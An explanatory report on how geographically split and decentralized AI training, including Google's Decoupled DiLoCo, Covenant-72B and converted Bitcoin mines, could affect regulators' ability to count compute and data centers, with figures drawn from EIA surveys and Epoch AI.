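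An inspector checking for AI computing would want much the same powers. Biden could grant them in this case because the mine had foreign owners and was close to the base. The order does mention the computers, but as possible tools for spying on the base. If an American company had built the same mine, or MineOne had built it far from any sensitive site, CFIUS would have had no obvious reason to investigate it.

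CleanSpark had agreed to buy the site and a second lot in Cheyenne for a total of $18.75 million a few days before the order, according to CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm*. CFIUS approved the buyer, and CleanSpark announced the purchase that September. It planned to mine bitcoin with 75 MW across the two sites and had 110 MW by late 2025. In May 2026, a CleanSpark executive called those 110 MW a candidate for AI and said a very large cloud company was next door, Barchart reported.

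The mine that the government forced its owners to sell may become an AI data center. If CleanSpark converts both sites, they would have enough power for about 100,000 H100-equivalents. CFIUS could presumably intervene again if a foreign company leased the land, but it probably could not if a foreign customer only rented the chips over the internet.

*President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024) reports that dozens of other Chinese-owned mines were still operating in the United States when Biden issued the order. *Following Wyoming Example, Feds Limit Foreign Crypto Mines Near Military Bases* (Jean, 2024) reports that the Treasury moved that November to add almost 60 military sites to the list that CFIUS protects. This lets CFIUS review more deals, but it still has to find out about them first.

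### Counting data centers instead

EIA has since begun surveying data centers, this time on a voluntary basis. In March 2026 it launched three pilots, in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and asked each to report on at least one (EIA, 2026). The questions cover energy sources, electricity use, the site and its servers.

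Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a mandatory survey. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey replied that the agency planned to develop one, this time with public comment, according to Warren's office (2026).

On November 27, 2026, EIA published a proposal for an annual survey that would cover every data center of 1 MW or more and have about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, and the first survey is due in 2027, so no one has to respond yet. The European Union already requires data centers of 0.5 MW or more to report their energy use.

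A limit of 1 MW is low enough to be useful. One megawatt powers about 900 H100s, which would take more than eight months to perform 10^25 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run split across ten sites would need about 2.5 MW at each, so all ten would have to respond. A 10^25 FLOP run split the same way would need only about 0.25 MW per site, and EIA would miss all ten. The limit applies to the power a site is designed for, so an owner can't avoid it by leaving a hall half empty.

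It isn't clear whether EIA's proposed survey would count a working Bitcoin mine as a data center. The proposal covers buildings, or separate parts of buildings, that house servers, storage and network equipment, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). If EIA leaves mines out, a converted mine would appear in the survey as a new data center, and someone with an old list of mines could identify it as a former mine. If EIA includes them, the site would already be in the survey, and EIA would notice a switch to AI only if it asked what kind of computers were inside.

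Authorities can also count mining sites by asking utilities, which have less reason than miners to object. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, which it already sends to electricity suppliers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a requirement that utilities in PJM, the grid region covering much of the eastern United States, report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. The register would include the biggest conversions but not an average CleanSpark mine.

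EIA will also have to decide who may see companies' answers, since confidentiality was one of the miners' main objections in 2024. Texas shares its register with the grid operator but not with the public. If EIA promises companies similar protection, an AI regulator might get state totals but not site addresses.

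## Training one model at distant data centers: Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

CleanSpark's five Mississippi mines, at about 13 MW each, together have enough power for about 59,000 H100-equivalents. In one building, that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. Using five separate sites for one training run is harder because the chips have to keep exchanging data. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, a training method that exchanges so little data that ordinary connections between data centers may be enough.

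### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model. At every step, each group takes a different portion of the training text and computes how each parameter should change to predict that text better. This list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same change, so their copies stay identical and the result is the same as if a single chip had processed all the text.

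The network therefore has to carry a full set of gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Sending a gradient and receiving the average takes about 43 trillion bits at 32 bits per parameter. A home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second would need eight days for one exchange. Training requires about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

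Even much faster links would have trouble keeping the chips busy. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model this size at several sites. The sites needed a connection of about 690 Gbps (billion bits per second) for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing.

Distance also causes delays. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light in a fiber-optic cable travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. But a signal covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, and the steps in the simulation lasted 20 seconds, so capacity is the bigger problem for sites that exchange data once per step.

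### DiLoCo, step by step

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. It lets each site train alone for a while before the sites compare results. One round goes as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same model, θ_old. The symbol θ stands for the full list of the model's parameters.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. Site number m ends up with a slightly different model, θ_m.
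3. Each site subtracts its new model from the old one, and the sites average these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

4. The sites use the average to update the old model, and everyone starts the next round from the result:

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

OuterOpt, the outer optimizer, is the rule for applying the average change. The simplest rule is to subtract Δ from θ_old. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, and two sites move it to 0.8 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so Δ is 0.3 and the new value is 0.7, the average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo's rule also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so repeated changes in the same direction build up. The researchers found this produced much better models than plain averaging.

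Each exchange transfers as much data as in ordinary training, but it happens only once every H steps. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, exchanging every 100 steps reduced the bandwidth that the 671-billion-parameter model needed from about 690 to 72 Gbps, and exchanging every 300 steps reduced it to 28 Gbps. At 20 seconds per step, sites that exchange every 300 steps would communicate once every 100 minutes.

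The price is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, so the resulting model may be worse.

### Sending the model in pieces

The original DiLoCo leaves the connection between sites idle for most of a round, then sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them in turn. With two fragments and H = 100, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it into their copy of the model when it arrives.

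Douillard and colleagues also compressed the updates. In their simulations of models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, sites needed only 1 to 5 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. The streaming version's requirement hardly grows with the model because a larger model takes longer over each step, which leaves more time to send data. A regulator therefore can't assume that slow connections will keep large models in large data centers.

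The method is harder to copy than it looks. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried training during the exchange without dividing the model into fragments. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the Google paper. Google had released no code, so the team had to ask Google's researchers for details that the Google paper left unclear.

### Letting every site run at its own speed

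In both of these versions, the sites still have to wait for each other, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). It divides the chips into independent groups, which could be in different data centers, and adds a central program called the syncer. This program keeps the shared version of the model and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

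Each group trains continuously and reports its progress to the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the groups that have reported, averages their changes, applies the outer update and sends the result to all groups. It can proceed with only one group's report, but if time allows, it waits briefly to include slower groups.

The syncer also gives each group a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

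Both numbers count what the group has done since it last received that fragment. A group that has processed more text gets more weight, especially if it did so in fewer steps. A group that stops briefly can carry on from its slightly outdated copy of the model and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a longer stop, it copies the current model from another group.

Decoupled DiLoCo could suit former Bitcoin mines with interruptible power, because if one site lost power, the others would carry on. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post announcing the method, Douillard (2026) reports that Google tested the loss of whole groups, which rejoined when they came back online.

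Decoupled DiLoCo is distributed rather than decentralized training, because one developer chooses the data, controls the syncer and ends up with the model.

### What Google tested

The researchers used eight groups of chips to train versions of Gemma 4, a Google model family, at three sizes. They compared these models with ordinarily trained ones on text and image tests. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

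| Parameters | Text: ordinary | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: ordinary | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo loses little or no quality at the scale tested. Its text scores are practically equal to those of ordinary training. Ordinary training did slightly better on images at every size, but when the researchers trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data, Decoupled DiLoCo did better on both text and images.

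But the scale is far below the frontier. One of the longest runs trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 3,300 times less than 10^26 FLOP.

Google's best-known result is also partly simulated. Chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The researchers used about a thousand real chips and simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would have if each failed once a year on average, which works out to one failure every 26 seconds. The 58% is for ordinary training with software that lets a run continue on the remaining chips when some fail. Without that software the figure is 27%, which Douillard charts beside the 88%.

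With 150,000 simulated chips, the gap narrows to 98% versus 88%. A 10^26 FLOP run over 100 days needs only about 23,000 H100s, so chip failures would be a minor problem. For a run of that size, Decoupled DiLoCo's main advantages are that it can use slow connections and keep training after the loss of a whole site.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different chips. In one test, four groups used one type of Google's TPU chips and four used another, and the slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest. The researchers then added random speed differences of 10%. When the syncer waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it didn't wait, the chips were never idle, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score recovered to 37.0. A developer could therefore add older chips to a run, including some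 no longer worth using alone.

Groups can also join temporarily. One simulation had four permanent groups and up to 12 more that became available on a daily cycle. The extra groups shortened training by 38% with Decoupled DiLoCo and by 20% with the ordinary method. An inspector's count of the chips in such a run would depend on the time of day.

### How much bandwidth does it need?

Douillard reports that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps where ordinary training needs 198 Gbps. Both figures are simulated requirements from the Decoupled DiLoCo paper, for a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. The 0.84 Gbps figure also depends on compressing the updates to a quarter of their usual size. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, still one-sixtieth of the requirement for ordinary training.

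A test over real distances is better evidence. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as it was with all the groups in one place. Douillard writes that existing internet connections between data centers can provide this much bandwidth, so nobody has to build a new network.

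He also says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. That comparison favors the method, because the researchers did not try to give the conventional run a better connection. The team concedes in the paper that the comparison is "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would arrange the capacity in advance. For a regulator, though, the useful finding is that the run worked without that arrangement.

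### What splitting costs

To measure how splitting up training affects a model's performance, Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with both ordinary training and the original DiLoCo. They compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at the smallest size and 1.1% higher at the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo's loss was slightly lower than ordinary training's at 2.4 billion parameters, and again at 4 billion and 10 billion.

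The trend may not hold with more copies. With four copies, the gap was 0.18% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. The researchers predicted the settings for these larger models instead of tuning them, which may explain the difference. They report no results for eight copies at those sizes.

Closing a loss gap of even 1% takes a lot of compute. In these experiments, loss was proportional to parameters^−0.095. Training text grew in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of parameters, and loss was proportional to compute^−0.048. Closing a gap of 1.1% therefore takes 1.011^(1/0.048), or about 1.25 times as much compute. For the 335-million-parameter model, where the gap was 2.0%, the factor is 1.5.

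Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. That looks slightly pessimistic for larger models, although a simple power law can understate the penalty because loss can't fall to zero. Epoch AI also extends the estimate to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of 6, which assumes that every eightfold increase in sites reduces effective compute by another factor of 1.5 (10,000 is about 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6). Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and the Google experiments support caution because a 2-billion-parameter model already scored lower on images with 16 groups than with eight.

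The table below applies Epoch AI's rule to a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP at a single site. It assumes a 100-day run, H100s running at half their peak speed, and about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. The last two rows go far beyond what Google has tested.

| Sites | Compute needed | H100s per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 23,000 | 26 MW |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,300 | 5 MW |
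| 100 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 570 | 0.6 MW |
| 1,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 90 | 0.1 MW |

The loss of efficiency is a mild deterrent to splitting up training. Eight sites need 50% more chips than one site, which the developer has to pay for. A hundred sites need 2.5 times as many as one site, but each is small enough to stay below the 1 MW limit in EIA's proposed survey.

The loss also makes a model threshold slightly stricter for split runs. A developer who trains across eight sites and stops just short of 10^26 FLOP gets a model about as good as one trained with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site.

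Memory sets a lower limit on the size of a site. Chips that share one copy of a model exchange data many times within each training step, so they have to be close together. Each site needs enough chips to hold a whole copy, unless the developer splits copies across sites, as some volunteer networks do. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for a model and the data kept about it during training. At that rate, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 terabytes, the memory of roughly 100 H100s, so a site in the table's last row would be too small to hold it.

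### Sites joined by fast fiber

The largest companies can avoid the loss of quality by paying for enough fiber to train in the ordinary way, as Google has done for years. In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood reports that Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, said the company trained Gemini, its main AI model, at multiple sites.

GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has joined its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, so they can work as one system. The network behind them has more than 120,000 miles of fiber, some of it repurposed, according to Converge Digest. Other companies are likely to follow. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for clusters too large for one building.

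Fast fiber also works for smaller runs. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with roughly 1,500 GPUs in each. The run was over 96% as fast as one using 3,072 GPUs in a single data center. If the GPUs were H100s, the two sites together had more than the 2,300 needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. In about 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

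The design uses ordinary training, so the sites would have to exchange gradients at every step. Each step would take just under five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange to keep the delay below 5%. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves most of the quarter second for sending data. But the model has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would have to carry 6 million Gbps, or 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

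Even this is affordable for a company building at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. Getting permits to lay fiber across several states may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites for as long as they can get the power.

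### What a regulator would still see

All of these fiber-linked projects would be easy to spot. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's design could power about 270,000 H100-equivalents, well above the reporting threshold for facilities in President Biden's 2023 order. Each project also has a single owner. Epoch AI concludes that governments can track training fairly easily as long as it happens in large data centers linked by dedicated fiber.

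Decoupled DiLoCo weakens the evidence from fiber the most. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network would need about 120 pairs of fibers along its whole length, which a company could hardly install unnoticed. Each pair has 64 channels, and the 72 Gbps in the DiLoCo simulation for a 671-billion-parameter model is less than a tenth of what one channel carries. A developer could lease that much from a network operator, which would create a contract and a bill but require no construction, and it is not unusual for a data center to lease a fast connection. Transformer's argument that new fiber would expose anyone outside the largest companies therefore holds for ordinary training but not for DiLoCo.

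Finding the owner is still possible, but it may take more work if the run is divided among eight landlords or cloud providers. The syncer connects all the sites, but it needs no AI chips, so it could run in a building that isn't on any list of AI data centers.

CleanSpark's Mississippi mines would be an easier case, because one listed company owns all five and has disclosed their power capacity. By Epoch AI's rule, splitting a run among them would make it take about 1.4 times as long, so matching a 10^26 FLOP model would take 54 days instead of 39. Each site would have about an eighth of the chips that would have triggered the 2023 facility threshold. But someone would first have to fill the mines with AI chips, which would cost about $1.6 billion at Hawesville's prices. A regulator would be more likely to notice that purchase than the data passing between the sites.

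## Training over the public internet: Covenant-72B

Dozens of independent contributors trained the language model Covenant-72B together over the internet, under rules set by the startup Covenant AI. CleanSpark's mines and Google's data centers, by contrast, are each under one owner. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the training as the largest run of its kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

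The run started in September 2025, and Covenant AI announced the finished model in March 2026. Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, said contributors needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips to be competitive. A B200 equals about 2.25 H100-equivalents, so eight equal about 18. At the prices Anthropic is paying in Hawesville, eight B200s would cost around half a million dollars.

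BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the contributors as anonymous people on home internet connections. They were anonymous, but most of their machines were probably in data centers, because a server with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, more than ten times what an average American home uses.

At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. Each round used work from up to 20 of them, and from 16.9 on average. Another seven or eight were usually submitting work as well, so they could replace contributors who left. With 20 contributors, the run had about 160 chips, equivalent to about 360 H100s. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares this with the tens to hundreds of thousands of chips used to train a frontier model.

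### How the updates shrink

As in Google's DiLoCo, contributors train alone and combine their changes at the end of each round, which here lasts 30 training steps. At 32 bits per parameter, one contributor's changes come to about 290 GB, which would take almost six hours to upload at 110 Mbps (million bits per second).

The run used a method called SparseLoCo to compress the changes:

1. Keep the largest. The software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the 64 largest in each block.
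2. Round them. Each kept change takes one of four possible values, which needs 2 bits instead of 32.
3. Carry the remainder forward. The contributor's computer stores whatever it didn't send, including the rounding errors, and adds 95% of it to the next round's changes.

For each parameter, the bookkeeping is:

total = 0.95 × old remainder + new change

new remainder = total − amount sent

Nothing is sent for a parameter if its total isn't among the 64 largest in its block. Suppose a parameter changes by 1 unit every round, and its total has to exceed 3 units to be sent. The total is 1 in the first round, 1.95 in the second and 2.85 in the third, then reaches 3.71 in the fourth and is sent. Small changes that keep pointing the same way are therefore still sent, but late.

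The upload also has to identify which parameter each change belongs to. A position within a block of 4,096 takes 12 bits, which brings each kept change to 14 bits and each block to 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, the block would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. The 290 GB shrinks to about 2 GB, six-sevenths of which is position data. Since contributors also exchange only once every 30 steps, each one uploads about 4,400 times less data than it would by sending its full changes at every step.

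### Do the chips stay busy?

In each round, contributors computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, the figure was 82%. Its contributors, up to 14 at once with eight H100s each, computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for more than eight minutes, even though the model was a seventh the size of Covenant-72B.

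Lidin and colleagues report the 94.5% for connections limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Those speeds don't fit their other figures. A contributor has to download updates from up to 19 others, about 38 GB in all, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Doing it in 70 seconds would take more than 4 Gbps. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip rather than each contributor. At the stated speeds, the chips would have computed for at most two-thirds of the time, which is wasteful but wouldn't have stopped the run.

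The 94.5% figure also doesn't measure how close the chips came to their peak speed while they were computing. With the published settings, a contributor processes 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, about a quarter of what eight B200s could process at peak speed. At that pace, the average number of contributors would need about 81 days to process 1.1 trillion tokens. A regulator who counted the chips and assumed they ran at half their peak speed would overestimate the run's training compute by a factor of two.

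### Checking and paying strangers

If anyone can join and the work pays, some people will send rubbish or copy their neighbors. Covenant AI's answer is Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own tokens for AI work. (A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly.) A participant called a validator, who has put up tokens as a deposit, tests how much each update improves the model:

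score = loss before the update − loss after the update

A useful update lowers the loss, so its score is positive. Testing every participant in every round would take too long, so the validator tests a random few and keeps a running ranking, much like chess ratings.

To catch copying, the system assigns each contributor its own portion of the training text. An honest update should improve the model most on its sender's portion, so one that doesn't may have been copied. Quicker checks catch updates that arrive late or come from a contributor whose copy of the model is out of date. Before combining the updates, the software rescales them so that one very large update can't outweigh the others.

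In the 2025 version, payment is proportional to the square of a contributor's lead over the lowest score. If three contributors lead by 1, 2 and 3 points, they receive 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14 of the money. Squaring rewards someone with many chips for running one strong entry instead of registering many weak ones.

Lidin and colleagues concede that a malicious contributor could still get past these checks. The organizers also can't tell exactly how many tokens anyone processed, because contributors send only their changes and may run improved software of their own. Covenant AI instead estimates the total from the number of contributors and the expected batch size. An error in that estimate can't matter much for a run 200 times below 10^26 FLOP, but under a law based on training compute, it could matter for a run that finished close to the threshold.

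### A 2023 model, without the data center

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralized models and two models trained in ordinary data centers. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Contributors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
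| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved only | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved only | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | One data center run | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | One data center run | 65.6 |

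Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, did no better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Covenant-72B is the first decentralized model of its size to perform about as well as a conventional one.

Covenant-72B was trained with a little over half the compute of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. It beat Llama 2 on MMLU and one of the other six tests, and lost on five. The comparison somewhat favors Covenant-72B, because developers have learned a lot about choosing training text since 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' data and training recipes differ. Still, splitting the work among strangers evidently didn't ruin the result. Clark says people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

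### What happened to the trillion-parameter run?

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a quarrel with Jacob Steeves, one of the network's founders. Steeves took over the training project, renamed it Teutonic and announced on Discord, "We are going to train 1 Trillion", according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in mid-to-late May.

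This was never likely, because a conventional model of that size, trained on as many tokens per parameter as Covenant-72B, would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Finishing the training in four weeks would take about 500 times Covenant-72B's computing speed. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less, but the plan would still have been a huge jump.

By August, Teutonic had produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, which it markets as 10 billion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest rather than a joint training run. Each contributor took the current best model, trained it further on their own and submitted the result. If the submission predicted text better by a clear margin, it became the new best model. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The final model scored 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which has about eight times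 as many parameters. However, nobody has documented the final model's training data or ruled out that the data included the test questions.

The contest may be harder for a regulator to deal with than a joint run. It divides training over time, with each contributor continuing from the last winner's model, and needs no fast connection. Nobody has published the total compute, and contributors did not have to report how much they used. It is also unclear whether the total should include the losing contributors' compute.

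Teutonic's next model is meant to have 110 billion parameters. When greyAll posted a copy in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the parameters were still random, so training hadn't begun. The model would use only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Covenant-72B took. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that another Bittensor project has shown it can train a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines connected by the internet, but that was a demonstration and didn't produce a finished model.

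The other notable run of 2026 was smaller but came closer to using ordinary people's computers. From May to June, the startup Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A consumer card can't hold a model of this size during training, so the software divides the model into seven stages and assigns each machine to one. The machines pass their intermediate results along the chain, compressed 100-fold. Contributors needed a connection of about 200 Mbps, and the run continued despite 607 departures in 40 days.

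It used 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. Its reported speed and efficiency imply that the whole network had the computing power of roughly 40 H100s. According to Pluralis Research's *Agora* dashboard, the company supplied 92% of the computing power early in the run and contributors supplied 8%.

No decentralized run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished since March.

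### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Making the attempts often takes more than 90% of the training time, according to Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*. The computers that make them never need each other's data. Each one downloads the latest model and uploads its attempts. The trainer can still use attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model.

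Miahi's team at Pluralis tested this using 14 Macs in four countries, with a single B200 GPU as the trainer. The 8.3-billion-parameter model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%.

The B200 published a new version of the model about every ten minutes. A full copy is 9 GB, which takes over ten minutes to download on a typical home connection. But each adjustment in reinforcement learning is so small that most parameters don't change once the software rounds them to 8 bits. The trainer sent only the parameters that had changed, which made the download about 110 times smaller and cut the download time to about seven seconds.

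Prime Intellect had already done this on a larger scale with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines made the attempts, and Epoch AI reports that the machines used four times as much compute as the trainer.

Most of the computing in such a run can therefore happen on machines that nobody would call a cluster, including laptops that no chip rule covers. The trainer is easier to find than these machines. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy, so a run with thousands of times more compute would need a correspondingly large trainer, probably in a data center. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a model already trained on text, and a group that wants a strong starting model must train it or download one that a company has released.

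### How far could these runs grow?

Epoch AI reviewed decentralized training in December 2025 and concluded that bandwidth probably won't limit its growth. INTELLECT-1 had used only two of the known ways to reduce communication, exchanging changes rarely and rounding them to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimated that rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times as large. Training that model on proportionally more text would take 64 times the compute. Covenant-72B has since borne out the estimate for model size, as it is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 and its exchanges were much shorter. It used only eight times the compute because it was trained on about the same amount of text.

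Getting enough money and chips is the harder part. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but if both trends continued, they would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that contributors can gather that much compute this decade, and compares these runs with two networks that did attract a lot of it.

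Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center and a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That price per gigawatt looks right, since a gigawatt would cost about $35 billion at Hawesville's prices.

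About 4,900 H100s running at half speed, less than 1% of the largest data center in May 2026, would match Folding@home's peak. As an estimate of what volunteers might give today, that peak is probably too low in one respect, because home computers have improved, but too high in another. Folding@home's volunteers lent machines they already owned, whereas a contributor to Covenant-72B needed half a million dollars' worth of chips or the money to rent them.

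Bitcoin shows that people will invest much more in a network if it pays them. But a network can't pay out more than its tokens are worth. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) puts the market value of all Bittensor's tokens at $2.12 billion, a fourteenth of what miners have invested in Bitcoin's infrastructure, and training is only one of the network's many projects. To perform 10^25 FLOP in the time Covenant-72B took, Bittensor would need about 350 contributors at a time instead of 17, with some $170 million of chips. For 10^26 FLOP, it would need 3,500 contributors and $1.7 billion of chips. The Bitcoin miners with the most power to offer are also leasing it to companies like Anthropic for 20 years at a fixed rent, which a network that pays in a volatile token will struggle to match.

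Epoch AI's figures contain two slips, and correcting them supports its conclusion. It put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 300 times slower than the largest data centers. But 160 B200s can't exceed 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and the run's settings imply about 8 × 10^16, so the gap is nearly 4,000-fold. Epoch AI also said the growth could last three to six years before reaching the scale that Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest. At 20-fold a year, even the 5,000-fold increase at the top of its range would take less than three years.

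The 20-fold annual growth rate now looks doubtful. Compute rose eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth in frontier training compute. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold figure depends heavily on the tiny experiments of 2020, and rapid growth is easier from a small base. The table projects both rates forward from Covenant-72B.

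| Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 20-fold a year | At fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 21 | March 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (Folding@home) | 44 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 210 | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP (Bitcoin) | 6,300 | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

If the faster trend had held, someone would have finished a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, but apparently nobody has. The slower trend fits better, if growth continues at all.

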